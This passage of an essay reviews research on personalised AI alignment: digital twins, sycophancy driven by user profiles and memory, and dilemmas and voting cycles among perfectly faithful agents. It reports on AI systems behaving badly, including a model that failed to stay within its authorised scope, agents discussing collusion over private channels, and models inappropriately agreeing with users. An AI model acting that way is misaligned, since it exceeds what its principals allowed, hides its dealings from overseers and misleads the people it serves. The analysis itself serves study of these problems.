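| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who knows nothing about the nurse can therefore score 75% by predicting the same answers for everybody. The third column better measures what the system has learned about her in particular. By that measure, an interview and a survey together get about two thirds of the way, which is still impressive. A smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers to the same questions got further, with an accuracy of 75.2%.

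For correlations there is a different correction, also due to Spearman. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities, meaning how consistently the person and the simulation each repeat themselves:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r_{\text{person}} \times r_{\text{simulation}}}}$$

On questions with ordered answers, Park and colleagues' simulations correlated with people's answers at 0.64, while people's own answers two weeks apart correlated at 0.76. Correcting for people's inconsistency gives 0.64/√0.76 ≈ 0.73. Park and colleagues report 0.74 because they also correct for the simulations' small inconsistencies. Both corrections treat inconsistency as random error around a stable opinion. If a participant really changed their mind within the two weeks, or never had an opinion, the corrected figure describes a match with a stable opinion that the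 participant didn't have.

A fairly short interview provides much of the benefit. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, leaving about 24 minutes of talk, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The shortened transcripts kept about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics.

None of this helped predict decisions about money. The participants played five games with real stakes, such as dividing a sum with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 on average when they used only demographics, and by 0.29 when they used the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everybody was off by 0.28. When people repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. This is a bad sign for a tool meant to bargain on someone's behalf, because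 it would need to predict how they weigh money against fairness when the money is real.

### Digital twins in new situations

A simulation of a real individual is often called a digital twin. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader test, with 19 new studies and 164 outcomes on subjects including hiring algorithms, misinformation and luxury goods. The researchers gave each twin its human's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then asked the humans and the twins the same new questions.

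Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a nurse answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 ≈ 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, a model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and one given only demographics scored 0.746, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full twins' score. Hundreds of personal answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy.

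Full information did raise the correlation between twins and humans, from 0.15 with demographics alone to 0.20. This can happen without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two nurses of the same age and background rate their stress at 3 and 5. A model given only demographics predicts 4 for both and is one point off each time. A twin that predicts 4 and 6 is also one point off each time, but it correctly identifies the more stressed nurse. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

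The errors were also systematic. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to the generic model's answers than to those of the people they represented. A nurse with unusual views would therefore probably get a twin with more typical views than hers. Twins were too rational and too well informed. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics.

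These results look much worse than Park and colleagues', partly because the tests are different. Park and colleagues asked about general attitudes to subjects such as politics, religion and family, and their participants had just spent two hours describing their lives. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about unfamiliar situations. They also used an older model, GPT-4.1, although newer ones, including Gemini 3 Pro, didn't do better in their tests. Park and colleagues' revised version repeats some of the checks and finds that simulations given an interview and a survey now match the actual person more often than they match the generic model (73% to 64%). So the tendency to make everybody alike seems at least partly fixable. The failure on decisions about money persisted.

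Researchers who use twins to predict opinion polls may not need a close match with individuals. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show that a model can predict an overall result correctly even when it is wrong about the groups within it. Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group prefer an option. A model that swaps the groups' preferences still correctly predicts that 50% of people overall prefer it, but would be useless for the nurse's purposes.

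*Identity from the Outside* points out that even excellent agreement with a person's recorded survey answers doesn't show that a simulation could pass for her in conversation, convince people who know her well, or stay accurate over time.

### Stated criteria and actual judgements

An obvious way to improve a tool is to ask people how they make decisions. Lin, Hirota and colleagues tried this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026). Nine experts scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness, then described their backgrounds and the criteria they had used. The researchers then edited a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to imitate each expert, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

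With background information alone, accuracy ranged from 20% to 39%. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points. They made no difference for one expert and raised accuracy by 2 points for the other. Adding the experts' explanations of particular scores didn't help much either.

People may rely on experience they can't put into words, or the experts may have invented tidy criteria to justify their scores, since they filled in the questionnaire after scoring. A small model may also make poor use of long descriptions, and Lin and colleagues accept that other models might behave differently.

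When the experts scored some of the proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged. The rest moved by one point, more often up than down. The percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores, and the exact figure deserves little weight. But any drift like this would make it harder for a tool to match the experts.

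This also affects how to read Poole and Jahanbakhsh's results, because they measured whether advice expresses the values someone reported in a questionnaire. If the nurse reports that she values security most but keeps choosing interesting work over secure work, advice that fits her answers perfectly could still fit her decisions badly.

Another approach is to infer preferences that people haven't stated. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who doesn't want to share their live location but asks how to keep their family informed. A service that sends a location pin on arrival technically respects this wish, but it also builds a record of the user's movements, which they would probably dislike even more. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to look for such problems. On a five-point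 scale, human evaluators' ratings of how well its replies fitted the user rose from 2.0 at the first turn of a conversation to 4.6 at the seventh, and averaged 3.92 over ten turns. A version only told to reason step by step averaged 3.72, so most of the improvement came from having a longer conversation.

### Learning from other users

New users haven't had a long conversation yet, so many systems use information from people who seem similar to them. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that writes several sets of scoring rules for a user, averages the scores they give, and then adds the average score from similar users. The model improved on earlier methods by an average of 2.31% on standard benchmarks. Using several sets of rules together with the scores from similar users improved results by about another 3%.

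This method gives similar users' rules as much weight as the person's own. Suppose the nurse's rules give a blunt letter 8 and a tactful one 6, while similar users' rules give them 4 and 7. The totals are 12 and 13, so the system picks the tactful letter, although she would prefer the blunt one. Using other people's rules is sensible when the system has little evidence about her, but an ideal tool would have to stop once it had better evidence.

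Other users can also help in a less obvious way, by teaching the system which features of an answer matter. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, works out when this succeeds. In Kang's model, everybody's preferences depend on the same hidden features of an answer, but each person weights them differently. User $i$'s reward for answer $a$ to question $x$ is

$$R_i(x,a) = \langle \lambda_i, \phi(x,a) \rangle$$

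where $\phi$ lists the features and $\lambda_i$ lists the user's weights. The system has to learn both from people's choices.

Suppose the features are warmth and caution, and every user gives warmth a weight of 2 and caution a weight of 1. An answer with warmth 1 and caution 2 is then worth 4 to every user, and so is an answer with warmth 2 and caution 0. The system can't learn from their choices that the answers are different. If some users have the opposite weights, the first answer is worth 5 to them and the second is worth 2, so the system can learn the difference from their choices.

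Kang proves that the best learning rates require users diverse enough that their weights together cover every direction in the features that could change which answer is best. With such users, a simple method keeps the total loss from imperfect recommendations below a fixed limit however long the system runs, whereas without them the loss keeps growing at least logarithmically for every method in a broad class. With diverse users, the data needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% takes only about twice as much data. It would take a hundred times as much if the amount grew like $1/\varepsilon$.

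This may help explain why personalisation works well in some experiments and does no better than an ordinary model in others. But the theorem assumes that each user's weights are fixed and that each user's best answer is better than the second-best by a clear margin. The first assumption is false for a nurse who wants one thing on Sunday and another on Thursday, however many users there are.

### Staying within authorised scope

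A system that has learned what someone wants must also act on it without exceeding its authority. In September 2026, OpenAI, one of the most advanced developers, shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Staying within scope is a much weaker requirement than serving someone's values. Suppose the nurse asks her tool to find someone to take her Saturday shift. If it reads her colleagues' private messages to see who is free, it has exceeded its scope, although it may understand what she wants. If it contacts only people she has approved but promises that she will work Christmas night in return, it may have stayed within its scope and still served her badly.

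OpenAI's tests concern one unreleased model, so we can't infer from them how often the tools people already use would do either of these things. But the tests are evidence against the idea that agents will become faithful simply by becoming more capable. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, so its decision not to is more credible evidence of a real problem.

### Memory, profiles and flattery

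It is harder to test whether a tool follows someone's changing values without steering them. The closest experiments are about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter people or agree with them when they shouldn't.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks and asked it an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, with and without information from these conversations, and measured how often the models failed to point out that the person asking had done something wrong. A short profile of the user, like those chatbots store as memory, increased these failures by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

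Jain and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even after invented conversations unrelated to the user. They also found that explanations of politics moved towards a user's views only when the model could infer those views. So having more information about a user can make a system more likely to repeat her opinions.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models for inappropriate agreement, where a good reply would have corrected or questioned the user. It didn't count other agreement, since a user may be right. The test used 3,298 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement, based on invented users. Putting a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

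Earlier conversations also raised the models' agreement with users, even when those conversations came from a different invented user. Long analytical texts slightly lowered agreement, so the length of the prompt wasn't the cause. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that personal conversation makes models more agreeable in general, which a more accurate profile wouldn't solve.

Adapting to some of the values in a profile might make a tool more likely to agree with the user when it shouldn't. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with scoring rules that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rules played these values down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so the result shows only that it can happen. But a tool that adapts to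 a nurse who values kindness should probably not treat correcting her as unkind.

A tool with a memory can also agree with a user's false claims about past conversations. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for chatbots with memory, includes questions about things the user never told the chatbot. If the nurse wrongly believes she told her tool in March that she wanted to leave the ward, a sycophantic tool confirms it, which gives her false evidence of a long-standing wish.

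These experiments measure how models respond to people, so they don't measure steering, which concerns how people respond to models. A tool that always agrees with the nurse may entrench her current views, while one that subtly argues with her may change them. A sycophancy test would detect only the first problem. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that advice matched to someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, which would also make a personalised tool better at steering. Researchers could measure steering by giving the tool to a random half of a group of nurses and comparing how much each half's values change over a year or two.

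### What researchers have measured

The table sets out the main results for each of the five requirements.

| Requirement | Main results | Systems tested | What these studies did not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn what the person values | Rank correlation of 0.52 between advice and value profile; 72.8% of survey answers right, when people repeat 79.5%; correlation of 0.20 in new situations | Llama-3.1-8B; Claude Opus 5.5; GPT-4.1 | Whether the match lasts through years of real decisions |
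| Settle which version counts | Experts repeated 37.5% of their scores after three months | None, since this result is about people | Whether any tool chooses well between a person's conflicting wishes |
| Act faithfully | Did not reliably stay within authorised scope | GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether an agent that stays within its scope also serves its principal's values |
| Follow change without steering | Inappropriate agreement up 6.97 points with a matching profile; memory raised agreement in some models but not others | 14 models in one study, five in another | How much a tool changes its user's values |
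| Show that it is doing all this | Correlation of 0.48 between automatic and human ratings of the values in a reply | GPT-4o-mini, as the rater | Whether users can tell a faithful tool from a flattering one |

Putting these figures into the formula that multiplies the probabilities of meeting each requirement would be a mistake, because a correlation of 0.52 isn't a 52% chance of success and the results come from different systems doing different tasks. The requirements may also conflict. A profile can help a model give the nurse advice that fits her values, but it can also make the model more likely to agree with her when she is wrong. Engineers who improve a tool's score for learning should therefore retest it for sycophancy.

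## Whether a perfect tool for every person would be enough

Experiments on personalised alignment mostly measure how well a system serves one person. Suppose engineers fix every flaw these experiments have found, and every nurse on a ward gets an ideal tool. The nurses would still compete for the same nights off and the same jobs. Several writers therefore assume a perfect or nearly perfect tool and look for the problems that remain.

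Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark develops a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model succeeds, but political polarisation rises sharply and Mark does nothing about it, so the model is directly aligned but socially misaligned. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, likewise argues that a system can be transparent and perform almost perfectly while serving one group at the expense of others. He concludes that alignment is a governance problem, which engineers can't solve alone.

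But Mark's users had no tools of their own. If everyone had one, each person would be represented, and the tools might be able to resolve the remaining problems among themselves.

### Two nurses and one promotion

The main argument against this hope is short:

1. Everyone has a tool that serves them perfectly.
2. People's interests conflict.
3. So the tools can jointly produce an outcome that is bad for everyone.

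The conclusion doesn't follow from these two premises. If two nurses want the last slice of cake, only one of them will be disappointed. The argument also needs some conflicts in which each person gains by taking a certain step whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if they all take it than if none do. Game theorists call the two-person version a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose Maria and Joan are the only candidates for a promotion worth 10 points to each of them. Either could take a weekend course that teaches nothing useful but looks good on an application. The lost free time would take 3 points off her score. If only one of them takes the course, she gets the job; otherwise the hospital tosses a coin. Each nurse's tool decides whether to enrol her. The table gives Maria's expected score, then Joan's.

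| | Joan skips the course | Joan takes the course |
|---|---|---|
| Maria skips the course | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Maria takes the course | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Joan skips the course, Maria gets 7 by taking it and 5 by skipping it. If Joan takes it, Maria gets 2 by taking it and 0 by skipping it. Maria's tool therefore enrols her, Joan's tool does the same, and each nurse gets 2. Neither tool has misunderstood anyone or made a mistake, but each nurse would have got 5 if both had skipped the course.

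The scores have to include everything the nurses care about, including each other. Suppose Maria counts each point Joan gets as worth $a$ points to herself. If Joan skips the course, Maria prefers to skip it too when

$$5 + 5a > 7$$

which means that $a$ must be above 0.4. The threshold is the same if Joan takes the course. So if each nurse cares even half as much about the other as about herself, the dilemma disappears. Korinek and Balwit make a more general point, that an AI system serving a perfect altruist would be socially aligned as well. They add that an altruist who is wrong about what society wants becomes a dictator. A commenter on *The case for more alignment target analysis (ATA)* similarly suggests aligning an AI with one person, or a small group, who wants everyone's values satisfied. These replies depend on what the people are like, which a better tool wouldn't change.

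It also matters who counts as "everyone". Suppose the course does teach something, and patients gain 4 points for each nurse who takes it. The total for nurses and patients is then 12 if both nurses take it and 10 if neither does, so the outcome that is worse for the nurses is better overall. Korinek and Balwit observe that society lets companies compete for the same reason, although each company's gains often come at its rivals' expense.

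### What a binding agreement assumes

If the tools are so capable, they should notice the dilemma and make a deal. Krier's proposal for AI agents that bargain on people's behalf depends on such deals. Suppose the course is useless again, and Maria's and Joan's tools agree that any nurse who takes it must give the other 3 points. If Joan skips it, Maria now gets 5 by skipping it and 4 by taking it. If Joan takes it, Maria gets 3 by skipping it and 2 by taking it. Skipping is better for Maria either way, and the same holds for Joan, so both skip the course and each gets 5.

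This is a good reply to the dilemma as described, but the deal needs more than faithful tools. Somebody has to find out whether Joan secretly took the course, and be able to prove it. LaCroix notes that people can sometimes observe an action without being able to verify it to a third party such as a court. Somebody also has to collect the 3 points if Joan refuses to hand them over. The tools might do both jobs, but only if their principals give them access to each other's records and money.

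The agreement also has to hold when someone changes her mind. Suppose Maria approves it on Sunday, and on Thursday she tells her tool to enrol her anyway and hide it from Joan. If Maria's tool always obeys her latest wish, Joan's tool has no reason to rely on its promises. If it holds Maria to her word, it has to act against what she wants on Thursday. So a tool that can make binding agreements needs a rule for whether to follow its principal's earlier commitment or later wish.

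The agreement may harm people outside it. If the course would have improved the nurses' work, their deal makes the patients 8 points worse off. Korinek and Balwit define an externality as an effect on people who neither agreed to it nor received compensation. The deal removes the externalities between the two nurses and creates one for the patients. The patients' tools could join the negotiation, but then the tools of everyone else with an interest in the hospital would join too.

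Finally, both sides must prefer the agreement to what happens without one. A reader of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, a forum post about coherent extrapolated volition, notes that people sometimes forget this in negotiations. Maria and Joan both want to avoid wasting a weekend, so they have something to offer each other. Someone who would enjoy seeing the talks fail is in a much stronger position.

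### Perfect knowledge of what everyone wants

Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines proposals for a powerful AI that takes its goal from billions of people. He assumes that the AI has a flawless account of what each person wants, or that each person has a perfect delegate. Any remaining problem must then come from how the AI combines their wishes.

One way to combine people's preferences is to choose any option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote. Cederborg imagines that 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. An AI following this rule would hurt the 49%, even though the majority hardly cares. In ordinary politics the majority would probably drop the idea, because persecuting nearly half the population risks a civil war.

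Another way is to give each person a utility function and pick the option with the highest total. To stop people from gaining influence by using bigger numbers, the AI first rescales each person's numbers to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. Cederborg's Bob assigns the maximum to exactly one option and the minimum to all the others. If there are $n$ options and the AI sets everyone's variance to 1, Bob's favourite ends up above the rest by

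$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{n-1}} \approx \sqrt{n}$$

With 10,000 options, that is about 100 points. Suppose an ordinary person considers half the options close to the best and the other half close to the worst. After rescaling, her best and worst options are only 2 points apart. Bob therefore outvotes 49 people who all consider his favourite one of the worst options. To outvote 8 billion people, he needs about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ options. That isn't many for an AI that can choose among all possible designs for its own successor.

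The AI could also let perfect delegates negotiate, with a random draw deciding whose wishes to follow if they fail to agree. This protects minorities from the 51%, but it gives an advantage to Bill, who believes that everyone else deserves to suffer. Suppose ten people negotiate, and Bill's preferred outcome would leave each of the others 1,000 points worse off. A one in ten chance of this is an expected loss of 100 points, so each of them would give up as much as 100 points to get Bill to agree to something else. If he only wanted them to lose 10 points each, they would give up no more than 1. Bill's bargaining power therefore grows with the harm he wants to do, even if he never bluffs.

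Cederborg argues that one possible remedy, allowing only actions that make nobody worse off, would leave the AI with no permissible options, because with billions of people, everything it could do, including nothing, makes things worse for someone. He argues that all these proposals fail because none gives each person meaningful influence over the goals the AI adopts concerning her.

In comments on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a reader objects that nobody is likely to build such an AI, because developers would prefer one that follows their own instructions. Cederborg replies that people could still build such an AI later, perhaps with the obedient AI's help. They couldn't have the obedient AI choose how to combine people's wishes, because people also disagree about how to settle disagreements.

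His cases apply most directly to something like zhukeepa's preference synthesizer, if it had the power to carry out its recommendations. They are less worrying for ten separate tools on a ward, because if the other nurses' tools agreed on something cruel to Maria, she could still complain, resign or go to court. Cederborg's point about civil war helps explain why this matters, since the majority behaves better when its victims can fight back.

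### Aligned agents in groups

Großmann thinks the difficulty is general. He says alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned systems may not be aligned as a group, and that even an aligned group can do harm once it deals with people, institutions and changing incentives. Some researchers respond by trying to align whole groups of agents. Großmann supports this work but argues that these researchers are conceding his point, because aligning individual systems was supposed to make them safe to deploy and evidently didn't.

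He cites four experiments from 2026. As he describes them, De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default position, and found that pressure to conform can move a whole population to the opposite position. Shen and colleagues built organisations out of models trained to follow the constitution of Claude, a written set of principles for that AI model. These organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. Nakamura and colleagues found that agents given a shared goal and a way to talk privately could end up pursuing conflicting goals, though those that discussed colluding didn't always do so. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents interact can substantially change what they decide together, even with identical models and prompts.

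Großmann concedes that the studies define alignment in different ways and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. This matters a great deal for the conformity experiment. Suppose eight of ten nurses want to keep the monthly staff meeting, but their tools recommend abolishing it because two other tools did. Those eight tools have failed to act faithfully, since an ideal tool wouldn't copy others against its principal's wishes. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen with ideal tools.

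The effect of order is different, because it can occur even if every agent is perfectly faithful. Suppose three nurses have to choose between three rotas by voting on two at a time, and their tools vote exactly as they would:

| Nurse | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | A | B | C |
| Joan | B | C | A |
| Ruth | C | A | B |

If they vote on A and B first, A wins and then loses to C. Whichever pair they start with, the winner loses to the remaining option, so whoever sets the order chooses the rota. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Korinek and Balwit cite Kenneth Arrow's later proof that, under some modest conditions, the only way to combine individual rankings without problems like this is to let one person decide everything.

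Großmann also points out that many institutions work only because using them takes effort. Anyone could always submit hundreds of comments or applications, but few people had the time. If each of the ten nurses' tools files 30 appeals a month against the rota, and the manager needs 20 minutes for each one, she spends 100 hours a month on appeals. Each appeal may be reasonable, and a tool that filed fewer would only put its own principal at a disadvantage, so this is the same kind of dilemma as Maria and Joan's.

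This shows only that the agents' faithfulness doesn't guarantee a good result, not that groups of faithful agents usually do badly. Großmann still considers alignment an important way to control risk, and wants it to complement political and institutional measures.

Andrew Critch reaches a similar conclusion, starting from worries about human extinction. He argues that giving each person more power through faithful AI doesn't automatically make society healthier or more likely to survive, and may speed up a destructive outcome. People would compete harder and fight over what each other's systems were doing and whether it was fair. He would rather build systems that fit into society from the start by being transparent and recognisably fair to outsiders.

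Critch accepts that a very well aligned AI might redesign itself to be more transparent because its principal doesn't want society to collapse, but he doesn't want to depend on this. The nurses' appeals suggest that he is right to be cautious. Every nurse may want the manager to have time for her other work, but one tool's restraint would save her only ten hours out of a hundred.

*The default outcome for aligned AGI still looks pretty bad* does not assume that everyone gets a tool. Its author expects the few people with early access to powerful AI to make themselves more intelligent, collect resources and end up fighting each other. One reader replies that many people with that much power would sincerely try to help others. Either way, giving everyone a tool would at least remove the head start those few people would have.

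### A separate universe for each person

Yampolskiy tries to avoid conflict altogether. He divides alignment with many people into learning what each person values, combining those values, and building a system that acts on them. He considers combining the values the hardest step, and probably impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests. So he assumes the learning succeeds and proposes giving each person a simulated world that adjusts to them.

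People could enter their worlds as computer emulations, or stay in their bodies while robots looked after them. The other inhabitants might be characters that behave like people but have no experiences. Users could undo actions they regretted, visit each other's worlds, or share one as long as they could also get a "divorce". Yampolskiy claims that this arrangement is better for everyone except those who want other people's values to be served less well.

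Bill is one of the exceptions. Yampolskiy acknowledges that people with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other people's worlds, or the physical world that runs them all. He also lists the problem of dividing up resources. Simulations can't remove this conflict when two people both want more computing power for their worlds. The other problems he lists are the psychological effects of living in a "fake" world and the difficulty of measuring users' satisfaction in a way that nobody can game.

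The more serious difficulty is that many people's values concern things outside their own experience. A nurse who wants her patients to recover wouldn't get what she wants in a simulated ward, because she would have the satisfaction of helping people without anyone being better off. Yampolskiy suggests that users should probably forget that they are in a simulation. The nurse might then feel satisfied, but only because she falsely believed that real patients were recovering. She also couldn't check whether her tool was serving her, so the tool would fail the requirement to show what it is doing.

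She could share a world with real people instead. But Yampolskiy accepts that a shared world matches each person's values less closely, and if Maria and Joan both wanted to run its hospital, they would have the same conflict as before. Separate worlds work best for people who care little about anyone else.

### Serving someone who can't understand the options

Even a person alone in her own universe might be hard to serve. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer assumes that people have found a way to align an AI as far beyond them as they are beyond ants, and asks whether they would like the result. Nobody can give an example of an option beyond human understanding, so he reverses the roles and writes imaginary memoirs of humans who serve ants.

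In one memoir, the humans build bridges and kill anteaters but never study disease, so they can only watch as the colonies die out. In another, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them in enormous farms to always have more to kill. Humans who may act only in ways that ants can recognise can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't develop a medicine. In the last memoir, a council decides what the ants would want if they understood physics, and concludes that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light.

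Conitzer thinks every version has shortcomings, though he admits he may have missed a better one. He also doubts that the council's question has an answer, since ants that could understand physics would be very different from ants. This problem arises even with a single principal, so agreement between tools would not solve it. It would affect a tool that offered a nurse something no human could understand, on the grounds that she would want it if she understood it, but it hardly affects one that helps her choose between two jobs she understands.

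### If the ideal tool is impossible

Most of these arguments assume the tool only for the sake of argument, so they could still be sound if nobody can ever build one, as long as the idea of it is coherent for the decision in question.

The dilemma requires only that Maria prefer a better chance of promotion to a free weekend, and that her tool act on that preference once. Even if she couldn't rank nursing against teaching, she could still have clear preferences about this promotion, so the dilemma would remain.

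The experiments Großmann cites used real agents, so they don't depend on whether an ideal tool is possible. For the same reason, they are weak evidence about ideal tools. His case against ideal tools rests mainly on examples like the vote on the rota and the flood of appeals. Critch's claim is also about systems that people might actually build.

In Cederborg's cases, the cruel majority and Bill need only have certain wishes, but Bob wins only if everyone has a number for every option. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right to doubt that everyone does, the total that the AI is supposed to maximise may not exist. That would undermine both the proposal and Cederborg's objection to it.

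Conitzer's last memoir would become more convincing if the ideal tool turned out to be incoherent, since it already suggests that some questions about what a person would want have no answer. Yampolskiy, by contrast, recommends that people build something, so the tool must be feasible, and so must the simulations and a trustworthy AI to run them.

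## Whether conclusions about a perfect tool hold for an imperfect one

Any tool that people could build, whether for Yampolskiy's worlds or for a hospital ward, would make mistakes. Most people who propose such tools accept this, but they tend to assume that an almost perfect tool would bring almost all the benefits of a perfect one. That assumption is sometimes right, but economists have known since the 1950s that it can be badly wrong.

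### The second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a theorem about what to do when one condition for an ideal outcome is out of reach. Suppose a planner decides how much of $n$ goods to produce. She wants the total benefit $F$ to be as large as possible, but her resources allow only the combinations for which $\Phi = 0$. At the best combination,

$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = \frac{\Phi_i}{\Phi_n} \quad \text{for every good } i$$

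where $F_i$ is the benefit of a little more of good $i$ and $\Phi_i$ measures the resources it uses. If a loaf takes twice the resources of an apple, for example, one more loaf must also be worth twice as much to people as one more apple. Now suppose that something, such as a monopoly, makes this condition fail for one good. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that the best combination still within reach will generally break the condition for other goods too. Meeting as many of the ideal conditions as possible is therefore not a reliable way to get the best result.

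A hypothetical paint factory has no competitors, so it keeps its price high and sells 60 tonnes a week. Competition would raise sales to 100 tonnes. Each of the extra 40 tonnes would be worth £50 more to buyers than it costs to make, but would do £80 of damage to a river. Ending the monopoly would therefore leave people £1,200 a week worse off unless somebody also dealt with the pollution, even though it seems to bring the market closer to the ideal.

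In political philosophy, David Estlund warns against a similar mistake, which he calls the fallacy of approximation. Even if a society with three features would be best, a society with only two of them may be worse than one with none. Similarly, a patient may do best on a strong painkiller together with a drug that protects her stomach from it. If the hospital has run out of the second drug, giving her the painkiller alone may do more harm than giving her neither.

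### One perfect agent out of two

The same thing can happen with personal AI agents. Suppose Joan won't sell her bicycle for less than £80, and Maria would pay up to £100 for it. Each one's agent states her limit to the other agent. If Maria's stated limit is at least as high as Joan's, the bicycle is sold at the price halfway between them. But both agents overstate the limits by £30, because Joan's takes her fondness for the bicycle as a sign that she would insist on a higher price, and Maria's takes her enthusiasm as a sign that she would pay more.

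| Agents | Joan's stated limit | Maria's stated limit | Price | Joan's gain | Maria's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both overstate | 110 | 130 | 120 | 40 | −20 | 20 |
| Only Maria's is perfect | 110 | 100 | No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Joan's is perfect | 80 | 130 | 105 | 25 | −5 | 20 |
| Both are perfect | 80 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

With two flawed agents, Maria overpays by £20, but the trade still goes through and the two women gain £20 in total. If only Maria gets a perfect agent, the trade fails. Haggling won't help, because Joan's agent mistakenly estimates that she needs £110. If both agents are perfect, each woman can gain £10.

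The flawed agents managed to trade because their errors cancelled out. If Joan's agent overstates by $s$ and Maria's by $b$, they trade whenever

$$100 + b \ge 80 + s$$

which means that $s$ can't exceed $b$ by more than 20. Correcting one error while leaving the other alone can push the difference past this limit.

This shows that improving an agent doesn't always increase the total gain, but it doesn't show that improvements usually do harm. Perfecting Joan's agent first would have kept the trade and cut the price to £105. Reducing the error of Maria's agent from £30 to £15 would also have kept the trade, and Maria would have overpaid by £12.50. A perfect agent can also prevent a bad trade. If Joan needed £105 and her agent reported this correctly, Maria's flawed agent would still buy the bicycle, and the two women would lose £5 between them.

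The example also does not show that Maria should refuse a perfect agent, since her own result improves from −£20 to zero while Joan loses. A regulator who cared only about the total would regret the change, but one who wanted to stop people from overpaying would welcome it. If everybody's agent improves at the same rate, the two errors stay equal, so the trade always goes through and the price falls steadily towards £90. The danger is greatest when some agents improve much sooner than others.

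### Right 99% of the time

Even rare mistakes add up when a tool makes many decisions. If a tool is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no mistake in 500 decisions is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$$

or about two thirds of one percent. At 50 decisions a day, its user would almost certainly see a mistake within ten days, and would see five on average. To have a 90% chance of none, the tool would need to be right about 99.98% of the time.

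Whether five mistakes matter depends on how much harm they do. If each correct decision saves a nurse one minute, the 495 correct ones save 495 minutes, so the tool is worth using as long as the average mistake does her less harm than losing 99 minutes would. A wrong grocery order probably does less harm than that, but an unwanted resignation letter does far more. A proposal designed around a perfect tool may also lack a procedure for undoing mistakes, since a perfect tool would not need one.

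The calculation changes if the errors aren't independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tool has misunderstood the nurse so thoroughly that it gets everything wrong, and otherwise it gets everything right. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but it has a 99% chance of getting all 500 decisions right and a 1% chance of getting all 500 wrong. Someone who knows only that a tool is 99% accurate can't tell whether its errors are independent.

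### Krier's bargaining agents

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) is a useful test because Krier recommends agents that he expects to be imperfect. He works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, people who harm each other could settle the matter between themselves without regulation.

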